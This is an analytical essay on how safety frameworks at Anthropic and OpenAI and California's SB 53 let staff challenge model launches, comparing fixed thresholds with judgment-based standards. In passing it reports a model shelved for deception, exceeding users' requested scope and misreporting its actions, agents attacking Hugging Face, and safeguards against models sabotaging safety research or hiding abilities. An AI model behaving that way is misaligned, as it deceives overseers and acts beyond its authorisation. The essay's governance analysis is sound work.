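Karnofsky thinks embarrassment is a strong incentive. He credits the old policy's successes mostly to everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anything that endangered the goal met resistance. He expects the fear of annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep motivating people without the threat of a halt. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will create the same incentive. He points out that public anger enforced the old commitments, and that Karnofsky was now treating that anger as another reason to make fewer commitments.

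Mowshowitz also thinks that even before the rewrite, at least with Opus 4.6, Anthropic was mostly deciding by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable, and that it was right to admit this. He has promised that if Anthropic ever pauses for a long period at a significant cost, he will say publicly that he was wrong.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable, but he objects to how Anthropic's staff had presented it. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had warned them that such protection was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He doesn't think people have committed to something if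 they can change it whenever they like.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic couldn't change the policy whenever it liked. He started pushing for a change in February 2025, and the new version came out a year later. That is a long time in AI, and during it a safety officer could still use the old text to hold the company to its commitments. But Habryka's prediction was correct, because the company dropped the requirement before any model reached the threshold, so nobody could invoke it.

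Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, which Mowshowitz quotes from TIME. Without thresholds that a model either has or hasn't crossed, danger may rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. This matters for staff in particular because an evaluator can ask for a meeting when a model has crossed a line, but it is awkward to ask for one because this month's model is slightly more worrying than last month's.

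Two writers at GovAI were rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little extra risk when in fact they added a lot.

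But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Launching without the promised safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, along with a justification for launching anyway, won't provoke the same reaction. They suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. For safety staff this seems a good compromise. It burdens the company much less than a pause, so there is less reason to deny that a model has reached the level, and it puts the evidence in front of the directors while they can still block the release.

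### Changing the requirement instead

A company can also accept that its model may have crossed a line and change what it must do in response. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about the security standard for its next level of safeguards. Until then, the standard had explicitly placed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" outside its scope, such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

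Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision. Karnofsky has since explained more fully that people at the company disagreed about how strict the standard was. Some believed it was meant to stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access to a model's weights from stealing them, while others thought it required less. He thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time the company had, and that the company probably met the looser one even without some of the security measures it had worked hardest on.

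Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it. He suspected the exemption covered a large share of the technical staff, since it seemed to apply to anyone with access to the systems that process the weights. Habryka says parts of the original standard were never achievable. Mowshowitz lists among the old policy's problems that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

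If the text was ambiguous, Anthropic was right to settle its meaning before claiming to comply, but it did so too late. A company that finds in January that a requirement is unrealistic can say so then, giving its security staff months to disagree. With eight days left before a major launch, anyone who objected was in effect asking to delay it.

The episode also shows the value of precise wording. On 13 May, a security engineer worried about a well-placed colleague stealing the weights could have pointed out that the footnote excluded only insiders working for a state. Two days later that argument no longer held, but Anthropic had needed to publish an amendment to remove it, and outsiders noticed. If the standard had required only "reasonable protection against insiders", Anthropic could have reached the same result by deciding what was reasonable, without publishing an amendment that people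 could criticise.

### How severe a consequence can be

These cases suggest that a consequence can be too severe for its trigger, and that a precise trigger can support a more severe consequence. To see why, suppose leaders think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a dangerous line, and that releasing it would do 100 units of harm if it has. The units cover harm to both the public and the company, as the leaders weigh them. The expected harm from releasing the model is then 20 units.

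If the threshold is a matter of judgment, leaders who consider only these burdens will find that the model has crossed it when the consequence has a burden below 20. If the threshold is a fixed trigger and the model has clearly set it off, they can avoid the consequence only by changing the rule. If changing the rule adds a burden of 30 in delay, effort and criticism, they will accept any consequence with a burden below 50.

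| Consequence | Cost | Judgment-based threshold | Fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay | 10 | Leaders accept it | Leaders accept it |
| Two-month delay | 35 | Leaders find the line uncrossed | Leaders accept it |
| Pause of a year | 80 | Leaders find the line uncrossed | Leaders change the rule |

The fixed trigger makes a difference only in the middle row, because either kind of threshold can secure a two-week delay and neither can secure a year-long one. Karnofsky's complaint applies to the bottom row, where a vague threshold gives leaders a reason to misjudge the model. A precise threshold would have given them a reason to rewrite the policy instead, though Anthropic rewrote its policy even without one.

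Many real leaders would find it hard to sign a determination they didn't believe, and an employee might expose them if they did. If they lose 10 by making a false finding, they will accept consequences of up to 30 under the judgment-based threshold, which is still too little for them to accept the two-month delay. The strength of the evidence matters more. If leaders are 90% sure that the model is over the line, the expected loss from going ahead is 90, and they will accept even the year-long pause under either kind of threshold. But leaders of a company in the grey zone are much less sure than that.

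The burden of changing the rule also varies a lot. Anthropic's rewrite took a year and drew a lot of criticism, while amending a footnote was probably much easier. If the burden of a change is only 5, the fixed trigger can carry a consequence of up to 25, and the two-month delay is lost again. A safety team may therefore gain more from a long notice period for policy changes than from a harsher consequence.

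The head of evaluations is in a fairly good position by this reasoning, because she wants only a two-week delay. Her company's leaders could admit that the model has crossed the line without risking too much if the framework then called for a two-week delay and a new decision. If it called for an indefinite halt, she would first have to persuade them to make a finding that might make them lose the product.

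## What staff can invoke when the standard is a judgment

If a policy only requires risk to be "acceptably low", the chief executive decides what is acceptable, but may also have to prove safety before a launch or explain the decision to launch afterwards. Staff can invoke both duties, and a duty to prove safety can restrict a company more than a numerical threshold does.

### The burden of proof in May 2025

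Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was clearly below the threshold for them, though it hadn't determined that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic later called this position a "zone of ambiguity".

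Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company's quick biology tests no longer supported such a case, so without better evidence by launch day, it had to use the safeguards.

With a numeric limit, a company can ignore much of this doubt. If the limit is ten practice networks and the model gets into nine, the product team doesn't have to explain the four near misses. It would have to explain them if the standard required it to show that the model is safe. Under that standard, the team also gains less by criticising the test. A product manager who calls the practice networks unrealistic weakens the case against a model that got into thirteen of them, but also admits that the company has little evidence of safety. If the testers run out of time, the safeguards stay on.

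An invented calculation shows how much the burden can matter. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. A dangerous model gets into each of the twenty networks with probability 0.6, and a safe one with probability 0.4. Each success then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After *k* successes the odds are

1.5ᵏ ÷ 1.5²⁰⁻ᵏ = 1.5²ᵏ⁻²⁰.

A score of nine gives a 31% chance that the model is dangerous, and a score of thirteen gives a 92% chance. Suppose whoever has the burden of proof must be 95% sure.

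| Condition | Scores that stop the launch | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product team must show that the model is safe | 7 or more | 99% | 75% |
| Fixed limit of ten networks | 11 or more | 76% | 13% |
| The evaluation team must show that the model is dangerous | 14 or more | 25% | Under 1% |

For any score from seven to thirteen, the side with the burden of proof loses. The head of evaluations would lose with her score of thirteen if she had to prove danger, but would win with a score of seven if the product team had to prove safety.

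But a duty to prove safety would also stop three quarters of the safe models. A company will probably accept that only if the consequence is fairly mild. In May 2025 Anthropic could release Opus 4 with the safeguards on, so it didn't have to cancel anything. It had published an outline of its plans for those safeguards seven months earlier.

The burden of proof gives staff leverage only if leaders can't meet it too easily, and real policies rarely say how sure anyone has to be that a model is safe. With a score of nine, the invented model is 69% likely to be safe, and a chief executive who finds that good enough can accept that the burden is on the company and still launch it. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy still required an affirmative case, but the company accepted a staff survey as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research.

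The burden of proof can also shift partway through a decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the people who want to launch a model must show that they have "sufficiently minimized" its risks, but only once the model reaches the High threshold. Before then, an evaluator has to persuade others that the model belongs in the High category, and she may not be able to use the wording on safeguards until she does.

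In August 2026, OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that its model Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as one reason for strengthening its precautions. It classified the model as Critical about two weeks later. Leaders can therefore act on uncertain evidence before a framework requires them to, but employees can't count on them to do so. OpenAI later proposed requiring safety documentation before a training run continues, which would make this kind of caution mandatory.

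The May 2025 decision shows that a standard without a number can lead a company to act when the evidence is inconclusive. Neither company's case shows that staff changed a reluctant leader's mind. Anthropic's leaders may have wanted the ASL-3 safeguards all along.

### Having to explain a change

When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place made the company's weak points easier to see. He has since watched colleagues discuss many proposals to exempt customers from the filters or change how the filters work. People have often objected that the company would have to "explain why in our next update".

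This may be the most direct public evidence of staff using a judgment-based policy in an argument with colleagues. It is one insider's recollection, and he doesn't say how many changes the objection stopped. He thinks it discourages changes that raise risk but doesn't completely bind the company.

The objection is plausible because it is easy to make. The report describes what the company did, so when somebody proposes doing something else, a colleague can point out the difference without proving that the change is dangerous, much as the junior evaluator could point to a score above ten.

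Anthropic has since added this duty to its policy. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practice consistent with that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

This is more useful to staff when the company has described the safeguard specifically. Almost any arrangement could count as "strong access controls". But if a report says that two people approve every exemption from a filter, a manager who wants to require only one approval has to explain the change. Staff who draft these reports can therefore help their colleagues in later arguments by being specific, though an executive can undo some of that help by making the wording vaguer.

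The duty is less useful at launch. Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, so an explanation may come long after the decision. Even when a new model needs its own analysis, a chief executive determined to launch can publish one and launch anyway. Having to explain a decision probably deters people more from granting one customer a convenient exemption than from launching a lucrative product.

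Anthropic also has to revisit some past decisions. If it starts using a sufficiently risky new model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. An evaluator whose objection was overruled could then point to what has happened since, which might strengthen her position next time but would come too late to change the original decision.

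### Comments, complaints and public goals

Anthropic's current policy gives staff several other ways to challenge a decision. Most of them let people present evidence or objections to the decision-makers, who keep the final say.

| Device | Who can use it | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | The staff experts who draft it | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust if comparisons with rivals play a major role |
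| Internal feedback | Colleagues whom Anthropic asks for comments | The same people who approve the Risk Report |
| Unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees, who can object to what the public version omits | The officer, chief executive, board or Trust, any of whom can find that it omits too much |
| Noncompliance report | Any member of staff, anonymously if they wish | Anthropic, which investigates and gives the board quarterly updates |
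| Frontier Safety Roadmap | All full-time employees, who can cite its goals | Anthropic, which can change the goals |

Anthropic has to ask for comments that identify weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This makes it somewhat safer to criticise a Risk Report, because someone who points out a weakness is doing what the company asked. But the policy doesn't require the chief executive to answer the comment.

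Sharing the full version with 200 people makes it harder for leaders to tell the public something much more reassuring than what they tell each other. Staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few redactions, so many more people can compare it with the public one. Anthropic must also acknowledge each redaction in the public version. If employees think the public version leaves out too much, they can raise this with the people whose finding can trigger an outside review.

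The noncompliance process has some strong protections. At least one person who can receive complaints must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly and document what it finds. Its quarterly updates to the board must cover all complaints, including those it didn't substantiate, so an executive can't keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. If the company substantiates a complaint and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

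The policy also promises protection from retaliation, separately from any protection the law provides. And it bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This matters because an employee who can resign and speak freely is harder to ignore. (Anonymity may be worth less on a specialist team, where three people might know about a problem and the other two can guess who complained.)

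The main limitation is that a noncompliance complaint must allege that the company breached a requirement. An evaluator could report that nobody asked for internal feedback, or that seven months have passed without a Risk Report. She would find it much harder to report that the chief executive considered all the evidence and reached a bad conclusion, because the policy leaves that judgment to the chief executive and the officer. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of compliance has the same limitation, since it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

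Anthropic's judgment-based policy contains fixed triggers, but they mostly apply to paperwork. The information in a Risk Report can be no more than 30 days old when Anthropic publishes it. If the company determines that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. An employee can check these limits by comparing dates, and they can help her insist that the company examine a danger and write about it, but they don't define how much danger is too much.

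The roadmap instead helps staff get other people to do safety work. Its goals aren't binding, so Anthropic can miss one without having to delay a model, but it must report the failure and any changes to the goals. It has also promised to try not to make goals easier simply because it can't meet them. A security engineer who needs people or computing power can point out that the company has publicly said it will finish the work.

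In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but a company can launch a research project without getting any results from it. Anthropic replaced the research goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

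Karnofsky argues that an achievable target is more useful to staff than an extreme one. When Anthropic was preparing the ASL-3 filters, many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people across the company. The filters were meant to be highly robust, and assessing that takes judgment, so the example supports judgment-based standards as well as fixed rules.

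Karnofsky writes that when the company turned to the next level of safeguards, the urgency disappeared because the goals seemed out of reach. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. If he is right, an impossible commitment doesn't even help staff get a budget. Karnofsky has an interest in saying so because he replaced those commitments with the roadmap, but most people who have worked under an impossible deadline will recognise the problem. He also admits he is unsure whether the robust filters were worth the effort.

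### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a safety assessment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for further directions.

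Kanchwala (2026) also reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

The public accounts don't show whether the decision was based on a set score or an overall assessment. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" fits both possibilities, and the published explanations don't include a required score for either evaluation. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This suggests that a model can't be used inside the company until it passes, but passing could depend on a panel's judgment or on a score.

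The comparison with the predecessor suggests another fixed trigger, requiring a new model to behave at least as well as the last one. An evaluator could invoke it without agreement on how much deception is acceptable. But it would need a margin for error. If the new model behaved exactly as well as the old one and the two tests were independent, it would still do worse on at least one test about 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²) and on both about 25%. OpenAI hasn't said it has such a rule.

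Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but couldn't tell how the company had made it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, called for "a way to determine how these decisions were made" and for independent oversight. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

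For safety staff, the case is encouraging but hard to learn from. OpenAI shelved the launch because of how the model tended to behave, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do. A company that checked only for a fixed list of dangerous abilities might have missed the problem. But Jain doesn't say whether her team had to persuade anyone. If the next model is slightly better and the product team says it is good enough, an evaluator can cite the shelving as a precedent but has no published score that the new model must reach.

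### Three days late

In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. This breach of a numeric limit was much easier to understand, but it mattered very little, since a model is unlikely to become much more dangerous in three days.

When Anthropic disclosed the delay that October, it listed three other shortcomings that were harder to notice. It had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy, although it thought the new ones were better. Its tests in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. And some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or giving it several attempts and keeping the best.

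The missing attempts could have mattered far more than the missing days. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A team that gives it one try could badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do with it. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial underestimation low and had disclosed the limitation in an internal report. But an employee who wanted to object would have had to know how the tests worked and argue that the missing attempts were important.

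An employee who could point to a date on the calendar would have won the argument immediately but gained almost nothing. Anthropic said that all four shortcomings posed minimal risk, and one lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

Numeric breaches aren't necessarily trivial. The three-month limit applied to the company's timetable, and breaching a limit on the model's abilities could be much more serious. But people tend to notice the breaches that are easiest to see, and a safety team that spends its time on those may have less left for a badly run test.

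### Leaders who don't already care

The main objection to all these devices is that they depend on leaders who care about safety. A chief executive who doesn't can ignore the internal comments and missed goals, publish a thin Risk Report, and approve the launch.

Karnofsky largely accepts this. He writes that nothing in Anthropic's text forces the reports or roadmaps to be good, and that such policies get most of their effect from people inside the company who take them seriously. He doesn't think anyone understands the risks well enough to write a policy that would improve a company where nobody cared. GovAI found the reports and roadmap valuable for transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

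The objection is strongest for the burden of proof, because the leaders who have to be convinced often want to launch, and they can accept a weak argument. Fixed triggers have the same problem, since leaders who don't care can waive a limit, choose an easy test or rewrite the policy. Fixed triggers still have one advantage with such leaders, who can meet a duty to write a report by writing a poor one but can't lower a test score that way.

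Many leaders will care about safety to some degree, but also about revenue, their reputation and keeping good staff, so having to publish a reason can change what they do even if it doesn't change how much they care about safety. Leaders may also disagree with each other. If a chief executive wants to launch but a director has doubts, the written feedback gives the director something specific to ask about, even if only after the decision.

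Karnofsky's own example supports this more modest case. Colleagues from different teams discussed exemptions from the filters, and the chief executive probably didn't take part in most of those discussions. Staff can use a duty to explain against another department even if it would be little use against the chief executive. This gives them some influence over the many small decisions that determine how well a safeguard works.

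Outside review does more to help staff whose leaders disagree with them. Anthropic's reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and it must ask them to publish their disagreements with a Risk Report. Karnofsky explains that the company is cautious about committing to this because a reviewer could make unreasonable criticisms, and Anthropic would find it hard to respond in public when the details are confidential. That same difficulty makes review valuable to a staff evaluator. If a reviewer shares her concern, leaders can't dismiss it as one employee's opinion. But Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report, and it doesn't have to delay a launch until they arrive.

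In August 2026, the two leading companies reached different conclusions about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. Both companies may have been right, since their models and problems differed. But because OpenAI's standard was a judgment, an employee who had wanted the pause a month earlier would have had to change Altman's mind.

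## How laws on safety frameworks change what staff can invoke

In California, an employee who can't change a chief executive's mind can sometimes take the dispute to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each company, not the state, writes its own thresholds, and their wording largely determines what the company can later be held legally responsible for.

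If the company in the invented case had put its ten-network limit in this framework, launching a model that got into thirteen networks would probably break state law as well as company policy. If the company had written "acceptably low" instead, the state would have to establish what that phrase required before it could show a violation.

### What SB 53 provides

A company must have a framework if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, and reviewing both when deciding whether to deploy a model.

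A company that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company the duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act has no provision for stopping a launch, so the head of evaluations can't use it to get her two weeks directly. She can tell the company's lawyers that launching on Thursday would break the law, and hope they tell the chief executive.

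The company can still change the framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The act requires no advance notice, so leaders could raise the limit on Wednesday, launch on Thursday and explain themselves the following month. (Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter here, since the company must publish changes by the day they take effect.)

SB 53 does more for staff who object. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The report can go to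 the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate, but the act doesn't list journalists or campaign groups.

If the company demotes her for reporting and she sues, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the demotion. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have demoted her anyway for legitimate reasons. In the earlier worked example, staff objected only when their chance of success was above 0.4. Protection like this should lower that threshold. The change matters most under a judgment-based standard, where the chance of success was only 0.3.

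An engineer on the product team probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, so its protection for reporting a danger doesn't apply to them. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report that the company has broken the law. Most of the workforce therefore needs a breach to report, and a precise framework makes one much easier to find.

### A missed date and a mistaken judgment

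Suppose two covered employees at the invented company write to the Attorney General about promises in its legal framework. One alleges that the company missed a testing date, and the other that it wrongly judged a model's risks to be "sufficiently minimized".

| | Missed testing date | Mistaken judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Full tests every three months | No release until risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
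| What the employee needs for a protected report | Reason to believe that the company missed the date | Reason to believe that the company broke its framework, or that there is a specific and substantial danger |
| What the state must prove to win a penalty | The deadline applied and the company missed it | The company didn't do what the framework required before release |
| The company's likely defence | The delay was short and harmless | The right people weighed the evidence and found the safeguards sufficient |

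The first employee can show that the company missed a deadline by checking the dates against the framework, without having to show that anyone was in danger. But because the penalty depends on severity, the company may pay very little for a harmless three-day delay.

The second employee knows that testers got past the filter four times in 300 attempts. She may be right that this is too many, but the framework gives the decision to the chief executive, who considered the figure and accepted it, and a bad decision isn't necessarily a breach. The state would have a better case if the chief executive never saw the figure, or if a message showed that leaders thought the filter inadequate and launched anyway.

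Her lawyer would therefore look for something easier to prove, such as the company's failure to write a justification that the framework required, or a false public statement that testers had failed to beat the filter. The act excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework itself.

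She could also report a danger without relying on the framework, so the company's drafting couldn't weaken her claim. She would need reasonable cause to think that a weak filter created a foreseeable risk on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but she wouldn't have to prove that the risk was real. The act would protect her for reporting the danger, but the company wouldn't face a penalty under it without a violation.

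### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework and thereby the new law.

The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

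OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that it needed the extra safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

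Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Still, there was some real doubt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary from April 2025, listed these safeguards for High cyber models in large-scale internal use, but added "probably". OpenAI had ten months to resolve the doubt before it mattered.

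OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's simulated attacks on networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it also reports that the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security lab, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also handled doubt about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't definitively measure autonomy either, but it accepted its experts' view and didn't apply the extra safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. This argument would have been much stronger if the framework had put the burden of proof on the company for both abilities.

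The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't seem to have announced any finding on the complaint by early December 2026. So we don't know whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading. Since the good-faith exception covers only statements, an honest misreading might not excuse a breach.

The ambiguity helped OpenAI even without a ruling, because OpenAI could read the framework as not requiring the safeguards and never had to show that it had them. An employee who wanted to support the complaint would struggle, because insiders know most about what the company did, and OpenAI was mainly disputing what its framework meant. Reinterpreting the framework was also easier than amending it, because SB 53 requires a published justification for a material amendment but not for a new reading of the existing text.

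A similar argument followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin thought the model involved looked "awfully like" it met the framework's Critical threshold, which would have required safeguards before development continued. On a "plain reading", Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought so too. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical about five weeks later. Outsiders could read the threshold as well as anyone, but OpenAI still decided whether a model met it.

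### Why lawyers may prefer a vaguer promise

Suppose a company expects to miss one testing deadline in five. If its framework gives a date, the state can prove a miss nine times in ten. If the framework promises only "regular testing", the state can prove one time in ten that the same delay broke the promise. With a penalty of $1 million for each proven miss, the expected penalty per deadline is

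0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $180,000

with the date, and $20,000 without it. The vaguer wording saves $160,000 per deadline, although the tests are just as late. These figures are invented, and the sums are trivial for a company with billions in revenue. But investigations and bad publicity also become more likely when a breach is easy to prove, and lawyers don't usually volunteer their clients for either.

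SB 53 does little to counter this. An earlier version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final version requires them to describe how they approach each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains that the earlier bill also required yearly audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to develop. Legislators removed the audit requirement. An analysis for the California Legislature lists other late changes, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

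An auditor might have pressed a company to define "regular". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without audits, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state therefore relies more on employees, but they need wording clear enough for them to recognise a breach.

New York's RAISE Act was also stricter at first. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required companies to describe their testing procedures in detail, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

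The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, goes further than SB 53 by requiring measurable risk tiers, but it still leaves much of the content to the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, combines sample wording with placeholder sections. Companies can also call a tier measurable without giving it a number. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the highest one contains no number and has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold in its voluntary framework.

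### A separate document for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework for legal compliance and another for their voluntary commitments. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, less than four months after the Midas Project's complaint, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI also uses the document for the EU Code.

The two documents define dangerous abilities in similar ways but differ in what they require the company to do.

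| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous level of cyber ability | Attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help | Nearly the same |
| Response at that level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels |
| Safeguards against misbehaviour by a High cyber model | Required, though OpenAI and its critics disagree about when | No specific requirement |
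| AI self-improvement | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No equivalent rate; the top tier for loss of control describes a model better than the best experts at most complex projects |

On these points the legal document is clearly looser, and it leaves out the requirement that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of ignoring. It does require OpenAI to assess the framework at least every 12 months, publish material changes within 30 days and decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. Like the dates in Anthropic's voluntary policy, these fixed deadlines mostly govern paperwork. Models must also undergo a set of evaluations before deployment, so an employee could report a launch that skipped them. But whether a model has reached a threshold remains a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI says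 only that it "may" consult outside experts.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework and decides which ones are necessary. The Safety Advisory Group and the head of safety systems can propose changes, and a board committee sees the material ones. No published evidence shows a lawyer asking anyone to remove a number. The legal department's role is consistent with the theory that lawyers prefer vague promises, but vague wording could also have more innocent causes, since one document has to satisfy laws in several places and covers risks such as manipulation, which OpenAI is still learning to assess.

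Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its compliance document from its voluntary policy. The Frontier Compliance Framework describes how Anthropic assesses models in tiers, applies safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic wrote that the law ensures companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". The law does make companies publish their changes, but it doesn't stop them from abandoning a commitment openly. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy to drop its promise to stop, and published a long explanation.

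The separation has an advantage, because companies would probably make fewer ambitious promises if every sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine. Anthropic kept adding numbers to its voluntary policy in 2026, including the fivefold cost limit in its threshold for automated research. The risk of fines may therefore push precise promises into documents that the state can't easily enforce, instead of eliminating them. An employee can still quote such a number in a meeting, but if she reports a breach to the Attorney General, she may first have to explain why a voluntary policy counts under SB 53.

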